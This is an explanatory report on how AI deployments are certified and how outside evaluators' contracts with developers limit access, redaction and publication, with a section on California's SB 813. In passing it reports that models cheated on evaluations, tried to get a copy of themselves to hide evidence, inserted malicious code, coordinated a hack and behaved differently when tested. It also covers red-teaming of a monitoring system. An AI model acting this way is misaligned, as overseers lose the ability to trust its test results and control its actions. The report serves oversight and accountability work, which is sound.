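# Independent review in the safety certification of AI deployments

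## What is a safety certificate for an AI deployment, and who can grant one?

A safety certificate for an AI deployment is a statement by a named body that a specified deployment met stated safety conditions at a stated time. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, inside or outside the developer's own company. Outside checkers already issue such statements about many things people rely on daily. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people understand the newest systems least.

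By 2026 several AI companies were asking for outside checks or agreeing to them. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called in October for a certification process that would adapt as the technology changes, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Safe, as They See It*. Two weeks earlier, six companies had promised independent assessment in the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary and leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, which Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, complains about in *Schellman CEO*. The dispute is therefore about who may issue a certificate. It may be enough for a developer to agree on terms with one other party, or certification may require an independent reviewer or a body that includes several affected groups.

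### Evaluations, audits, licences and system cards

"Certified", "tested" and "audited" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses. The result is a measurement. If a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, nobody can tell whether that is acceptable until somebody has set a limit.

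An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using evidence the public cannot see, such as training records or interviews with staff. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for product testing and certification, defines the aim of an audit as finding "the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". A developer may meet only some of the requirements, so an audit can end in a list of faults and no certificate.

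A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would be illegal without it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a "release gate", in which regulators would use the results of independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model, and could demand more tests or safeguards first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for something close to this in a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He compared frontier models to airplanes and called for a power to block or reverse their release. A certificate can serve as evidence for a licence, but it does not itself authorise a release. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, sells a voluntary certificate for AI products and states on PresseBox that the certificate neither replaces the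 manufacturer's own EU declaration of conformity nor entitles the manufacturer to use the CE mark.

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's properties and risks, usually published at release. Many include findings from outside testers, but the developer writes the document, and NPR found that details of how testers reached their results can be scant. A system card comes close to a certificate only when the developer uses it to declare that a particular deployment meets conditions set in advance, in which case the developer is the certifier.

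### A hospital group and its triage assistant

A hypothetical example helps show the parts of a certificate. A hospital group wants to use a triage assistant in its emergency departments. A software vendor built the assistant on a frontier model that it rents from the model's developer. A nurse enters the patient's complaint, pulse and blood pressure, the assistant proposes a level of urgency, and the nurse accepts or overrides it. If the assistant mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and a busy nurse accepts its proposal, the patient waits when she should not. She has no contract with the vendor or the developer and probably does not know that the model exists.

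Before the hospital group switches the assistant on, someone has to state that it is safe enough. That statement needs a claim, a standard, evidence and a decision.

The claim identifies what the issuer is vouching for. "The model is safe" is useless here, because the same model may also be used in a homework helper. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. In the hospital, an assistant that proposes an urgency level to a nurse is one deployment. If the same assistant reorders the waiting list on its own, that is a different deployment and needs its own claim, even though the model is unchanged.

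The standard is the set of conditions the deployment has to meet. ISO/IEC allows these to be detailed or general. The choice matters because a general condition, such as "clinically appropriate performance", leaves the assessor to decide later what it means. If the standard instead allows the assistant to rate at most one in 1,000 life-threatening cases as non-urgent, the assistant has a definite limit that it can fail to meet.

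The evidence is what the assessor gathers to compare the deployment with the standard, and it must be strong enough to support the claim. If a tester runs the assistant on 300 independent, representative life-threatening cases and finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is about one in 100 (roughly 3/n for n cases without a miss). To support a claim of one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 such cases without a miss. More cases do not fix every weakness in the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

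The decision is a judgement of whether the evidence meets the standard. ISO/IEC separates it from the gathering of evidence, with a review in between of whether the evidence was suitable and adequate. The separation matters when two competent readers with good evidence disagree. Brinsa describes such a disagreement from October 2026, over a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each replayed the transcript with other models. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack in 0 to 13% of runs, against 83% for Mythos 5, and doubted that awareness of being tested explained the drop. The institute thought it unclear whether the newer models were better behaved or only more aware of the test. By default, the developer's interpretation determines whether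 a model is released.

Reviewers who find a fault may also lack the power to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

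### The maker, the user and the outsider

Product certification has long classified assessors by their relation to what they assess. ISO/IEC calls an assessment first-party when the organisation that provides the product carries it out. The assessment is still first-party if the triage vendor pays a consultancy that works on the vendor's behalf and under its control.

In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in the product as a user, or represents people who do. The hospital group would be a second party if it tried the assistant on its own past cases. ISO/IEC also lists consumer advocacy organisations and regulators that protect consumers as second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

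ISO/IEC calls a first-party statement a "declaration" and a third-party statement about a product a "certification". It has no term for second-party statements. In the strict sense, then, only a third party can certify, and "self-certification" is a declaration. The definition at the start is deliberately wider because people disagree about whether a declaration or a negotiated statement can serve the purpose of a certificate.

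ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and uses a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator that no AI company controls may still depend on one company's fees, or, in a case Desai raises, may have helped design the safeguards it is checking. This report therefore uses a stricter definition of independent review, in which the developer neither owns nor governs the reviewer and the reviewer's income does not depend on what it finds.

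### Four arrangements

Different parties can be responsible for different parts of a certificate, and the power to revoke it can belong to someone else. Most current proposals and practices fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who gathers the evidence | Who decides that the deployment meets it | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
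| Bilateral terms | The developer and one other party, by negotiation | Either party, within the agreed access | Whoever the contract names, otherwise the developer | Whoever the contract allows |
| Independent review | The reviewer, a standards body or a public authority | The reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer |
| Multi-stakeholder review | A body in which affected or expert groups have a defined say | That body, or auditors it recognises | That body, or an auditor applying its standard | Whichever of them issued the certificate |

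Self-certification is the easiest kind to recognise in current practice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. A developer that tests a model against its own framework, finds the result acceptable and releases the model has carried out every part of the certification itself. Outsiders may object, but they cannot withdraw the certification because they did not grant it.

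The terms of a bilateral agreement depend on who the other party is. A large customer such as the hospital group can refuse to buy, whereas an evaluator usually writes a report and the developer decides whether to release. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. Apollo is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them. Such deep access may produce excellent evidence, but a certificate would still need an agreed standard and someone other than OpenAI to decide whether the evidence meets it.

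Under independent review, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw its certificate when the deployment no longer meets the standard. This power matters more than usual for AI because vendors change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate stays valid only while its underlying assumptions hold, and drops in grade or goes back for review after a material change. If the triage vendor moved its assistant to a new model, the old certificate would lapse or return to the reviewer. But the hospital could keep using the assistant after the reviewer withdrew the certificate, unless a law or contract required it to stop.

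California has drafted two different versions of multi-stakeholder review. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a bill under which the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", whose certificate would have shielded a developer from civil liability. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, the bill instead proposed a commission that would write standards for auditors to apply. The commission would have had seats for a large and a small AI business, an academic, civil society and workers, alongside the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board. These stakeholders would have helped write the standards but would not have voted on any particular model. The commission would also have written procedures for ending an auditor's registration. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom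 eventually signed, outside assessment is voluntary, according to Senator McNerney's office.

Multi-stakeholder review should not be ranked as the most independent of the four, because consumer groups have a user interest in ISO/IEC's sense, and a panel that includes them is not purely a third party. Patients' representatives on a triage panel, for example, would be there because they have a stake, and they would contribute a view on how many missed heart attacks are tolerable. An outside laboratory can measure the miss rate, but it has no special standing to say what the limit should be.

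These arrangements can also be combined. Patients and nurses could help set the limit, a laboratory could run the tests, and the hospital's contract could oblige the vendor to switch the assistant off if the laboratory withdrew its certificate. A review may also be both independent and bilateral, since the first word describes the reviewer and the second describes the terms. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed to NPR's readers that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, yet it sees OpenAI's internal systems because OpenAI agreed to let it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant such access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

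### What frontier models carry today

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known third-party certificate stating that a frontier model, or a specific deployment of one, met a safety standard, though one may exist privately. Companies do display certificates, but these cover things other than whether a model or deployment met a safety standard.

Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An outside body issued it, so it is a certificate in the full sense, but it covers the company's policies and processes for handling AI risk. A company can hold one and still release a model that misbehaves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has had a certificate under the same standard since November 2024. It covers several services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and AWS passed a follow-up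 audit with no findings a year later. These cases show that certification works for AI companies, but nobody has yet publicly applied it to the safety of a frontier model.

Certifiers have come closer to certifying finished products. In October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, launched an independent test of finished applications that use language models, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The test covers the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, and can measure qualities such as correctness and factual consistency. It produces an evaluation, not a certificate. A companion scheme certifies how well a company identifies and manages the risks of a particular product. BSI also offers certification of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, under a scheme from the company AIUC. Desai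 reports that a related offering includes retesting every quarter.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in verification and compliance.

The hospital group could therefore commission a test of its triage assistant this month, and perhaps get a certificate for how the vendor manages the product's risks. Certifying the underlying model would be harder. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model it builds on, and they place the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of their four proposed audit grades. For that model, the hospital group would have the developer's system card and whatever outside evaluators had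 been able to publish.

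## How do reviews agreed between a developer and one other party work?

What an outside evaluator can publish about a frontier model depends largely on its contract with the developer. The developer controls the model, the training records and access to the staff who know how both were made, so an evaluator that needs any of these must first agree terms with the developer. The terms usually cover scope, access, duration, confidentiality, redaction, publication, payment and termination. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from several such contracts, and in 2026 evaluators began to describe the conditions they work under.

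Three arrangements from 2026 show how much the terms can vary. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems under the top tier of a three-tier scheme. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company.

### Scope

The scope clause sets the question the evaluator will try to answer. In June METR mostly asked how capable Sol was. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating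 as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. So OpenAI wrote the threshold and provided part of the evidence, and METR contributed its own tests and judgement.

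OpenAI's four November agreements differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the search for covert misbehaviour into four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the trainers did not intend).

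METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will monitor training runs and help debug them. Its work is the furthest from a review, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work. If Goodfire worked under OpenAI's control, its work would be a first-party assessment.

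A developer can narrow a review a great deal at this stage without hiding anything. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, the ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it cannot simply move on to another run if it finds something worrying. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depends on the two sides agreeing its scope. The four reviews leave a serious gap for certification because, as Thezvi objects, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

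### Access

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, which let METR send requests to both and receive their outputs. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

This was enough to catch cheating, but METR says it would not be enough for a model that showed less misconduct. Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had itself caught and reported other incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably also catch something worse. If the next model shows much less misconduct, it may have improved, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot tell which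 from the model's answers alone, so they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. This may matter as much as the company hardware, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

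Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review in which the two organizations negotiated what the evaluators can access. They get a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions.

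Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the data look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may suggest employees it wants to speak to, and OpenAI selects them. The promise about unfavourable data is useful but hard to check, because an evaluator that has not seen a document cannot easily judge whether security was the real reason for withholding it.

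Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) takes these controls as proof that the reviews are not independent. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of its description. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to enter the building, for example, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The access is also less than the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable.

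Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls hearing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's pledge. Thezvi, who quotes him, welcomes the pilots as a first step but agrees that they do not fulfil the pledge. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not answer its main questions. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its story may only restate limits that Apollo accepted in November.

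### Duration

A short review can end before important evidence arrives, as nearly happened after OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behavior for METR, working on OpenAI's premises, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation was planned for two days. According to Reuters, it took six, spread over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

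Even six days was too little time for people to read the material. According to Mother Jones, the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Later reviews are longer. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Transluce has six weeks from early December and intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment of about eight weeks. Apollo's team of six has four months. All of these reviews last for a fixed period, and a developer may change its models or safeguards after the evaluators leave.

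### Confidentiality

A confidentiality clause can restrict what evaluators disclose about their own findings. In one of the extracts OpenAI published, "confidential information" includes the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement and what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's technology and research. An evaluator bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what the terms were.

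Under another extract, the evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research publications if it reveals no confidential information and gets OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes the outputs of "non-public models", which the contract defines as models, versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

Suppose an evaluator discovers in May that an unreleased version deceives its users. If OpenAI releases that exact version in June, the model is no longer non-public, although the evaluator still needs approval to publish. If OpenAI changes the model before releasing it, the tested version is still non-public, and the finding remains confidential even if the released model has the same fault. This matters because tests before release often use early versions. Under a third extract, most confidentiality duties lapse after two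 years, except for trade secrets.

Under a separate rule for conversations, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but a true and important remark may go unpublished when no log exists.

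Developers have secrets worth protecting. According to Reuters, they worry that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. METR itself considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

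### Redaction

A redaction right lets a developer remove information from a report and leave the rest. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. For instance, a description of how a monitor works could help a competitor, but it could also show why the monitor misses certain attacks.

Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded team sees. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Under either agreement, readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will send its complete findings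 to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redaction to narrowly defined categories. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among them. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, which gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories.

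A developer can influence a report through feedback as well as redaction, and an evaluator that depends on invitations may soften its report without being asked. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to their conclusions. But METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though no clause required them to consider it.

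### Publication

The Sol evaluation shows that a developer can have considerable power over publication without using it. METR disclosed at the start of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR could also publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or rely on it for accountability.

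METR's account gives good reason to believe that OpenAI behaved well on this occasion. But if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might never have learned about it. A hospital group choosing a model for its triage assistant would see the same published page whether METR had found no further problem or found one it could not mention.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

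Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval when working with new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but it also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's own contract extracts from a year earlier are stricter, since they require written approval before any publication. The companies' replies therefore describe a real change from older terms, at least for some evaluators.

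Anthropic announced its three tiers of evaluators on 15 October, with publication rights that depend on trust. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second.

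METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. The scheme is a sensible way to build trust with newcomers, which may include Faculty, Accenture's AI business. But an evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to publish its first findings, and Anthropic then decides whether it can publish later ones without permission.

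Transluce controls its own report on OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters for certification because a model can do harm outside the company before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face incident shows. If Transluce tested an internal model and found it dangerous, only OpenAI and the board committee would learn the result. Transluce also could not issue a public certificate for an internal deployment, even if the review went well.

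### Payment

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, and states that this compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money, including METR, according to its *Featured Research*. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

These terms rule out the most direct kind of bribe, a fee for a good result. They don't settle whether OpenAI will use the same evaluator again, and evaluators, paid or unpaid, may want to be invited back.

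### Termination and disputes

Evaluators reveal less about how a review can end than about any other clause. The clearest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that covered several companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR did not flag every such change. If a company had withdrawn because it expected worrying results, readers would not have known it had taken part. METR acknowledged it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

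Transluce's agreement has a procedure for disputes short of a walkout. A disagreement over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which has power over releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested a delay, according to trial evidence quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign found this encouraging but still doubts that the nonprofit oversees the company as independently as it should. Transluce therefore has a realistic way to get a release delayed because of a finding, if the committee agrees.

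Evaluators have started to ask for common minimum terms. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. More than 200 researchers have called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in a signed letter.

### Testing agreements with governments

The other party to a bilateral agreement can also be a government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British science and technology ministry. Both test frontier models that companies make available to them, sometimes before release. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with both, and in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* it calls the agreements voluntary.

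Neither body appears able to block a release under these agreements. A company could promise in a voluntary agreement to wait for the government's results, but no such promise is publicly known. OpenAI lists its work with the two bodies alongside expert advisory groups and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. All of these inform OpenAI's decisions, but the company still makes them. Amodei's request in June for a public power to block or reverse releases also suggests he did not think CAISI already had one.

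A government tester may still have more influence than a nonprofit, because a company that ignored a serious warning from CAISI would be ignoring an agency of the government that could later regulate it. That may well make the company hesitate, but this influence depends on politics, and an official who objects to a release cannot use the testing agreement to stop it.

### The White House Accord

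The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September 2026, commits companies to outside review in general terms and leaves the contracts to them. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
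2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection actually work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Some fit those commitments better than others. The three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring system was the kind of direct test the third layer calls for, and METR's proposed second assessment would be another. Transluce's unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee would connect the third layer to the fourth. Goodfire's help with debugging looks more like part of the first layer,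 since it improves OpenAI's own controls.

The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be, how they should test, or what a board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. It also does not require the results to be published. No federal agency supervises compliance, and the accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, a company could satisfy the third layer with something like METR's access at Anthropic or with a much weaker contract whose findings the public never sees.

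### Who can refuse, narrow, stop or publish

In the table, "refuse" means turning down a review or a request for access, "narrow" means limiting the questions or the published evidence, and "stop" means holding back a model's release. The evaluators can also decline to take part. In every row, the developer makes the final decision on release.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who can narrow | Who can stop | Who can publish |
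|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI, through the access it gave and its review of the post | OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's approval of the post |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company, which could also leave silently | Each company, by redacting or anonymising its information | Each company | METR, without the companies' approval of the report |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The evaluator, with Anthropic's approval |
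| Anthropic, second tier | Anthropic | Anthropic, by redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | Anthropic | The evaluator, without approval |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Anthropic, for customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic, by narrowly defined redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Anthropic | METR, without approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI, on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI, by selecting interviewees and requesting redactions | OpenAI | Apollo, except for employees' statements that nobody has attested or independently established |
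| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, though Transluce will report refusals | OpenAI, by requesting redactions | OpenAI | Transluce, on released models only |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | Both, by agreeing the scope; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI | METR, if OpenAI follows its stated practice of redacting only confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Both, by agreement | OpenAI | Goodfire, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
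| Agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The developer, because they are voluntary | Both, by agreement | The developer | Depends on the agreement |
| White House Accord | The company, without a legal penalty | The company and its chosen auditor | The company; the board committee's powers are undefined | Depends on the contract; nobody has a duty to publish |

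## Where does the law require outside review?

The evaluators who negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic could see only what each company agreed to show them. A law can require developers to give outside reviewers access, but as of early December 2026 few laws do. California requires independent audits of companion chatbots that allow child users. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of the largest frontier developers. The European Union requires an outside certifier for some high-risk AI systems but lets providers assess many others themselves. None of these laws requires an outside reviewer to approve a frontier model before its release.

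### SB 813: from legal shield to voluntary scheme

In 2025 California's SB 813 proposed giving certified developers what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield" against lawsuits. Under the March version, each private certifier would have given the Attorney General a plan explaining how it would audit models, how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one. The Attorney General could have accepted or rejected the plan but not changed it.

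The shield was an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the accusation is true. If the hospital group's triage assistant had held a certificate on the day it mistook a patient's heart attack for indigestion, she could have proved that the vendor was careless and still lost, unless she could show intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity gives companies less reason to take care and forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause.

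The committee's analysis also found that the checks on certifiers were weak. The bill set no threshold for a certifier's independence from the AI industry, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified to be certifiers and counted itself among them. Fathom hoped to do the certifying that the bill would reward, though this doesn't show that it wanted lenient rules.

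Legislators weakened the liability shield within weeks. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version from May in which a certificate created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under that version, the patient could have won with enough evidence of carelessness, but she would have had to get it from a company she had never dealt with. The bill stalled in committee later that month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

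The bill returned in January 2026 without the liability protection and with a state standards commission in place of the Attorney General. By June the commission was to write two levels of standard, one for systems that complied with state law and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The bill's successive digests show that in late August legislators dropped the commission and both levels of standard, and gave the remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

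| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the outside reviewers | What the reviewers would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Certify models and applications | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | Certify models and applications | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person can rebut |
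| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess systems against the commission's standards | No protection for passing |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods that they describe when they apply | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

The chaptered text (the version that became law) keeps the idea that the state should identify competent outside reviewers, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company a market rate, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

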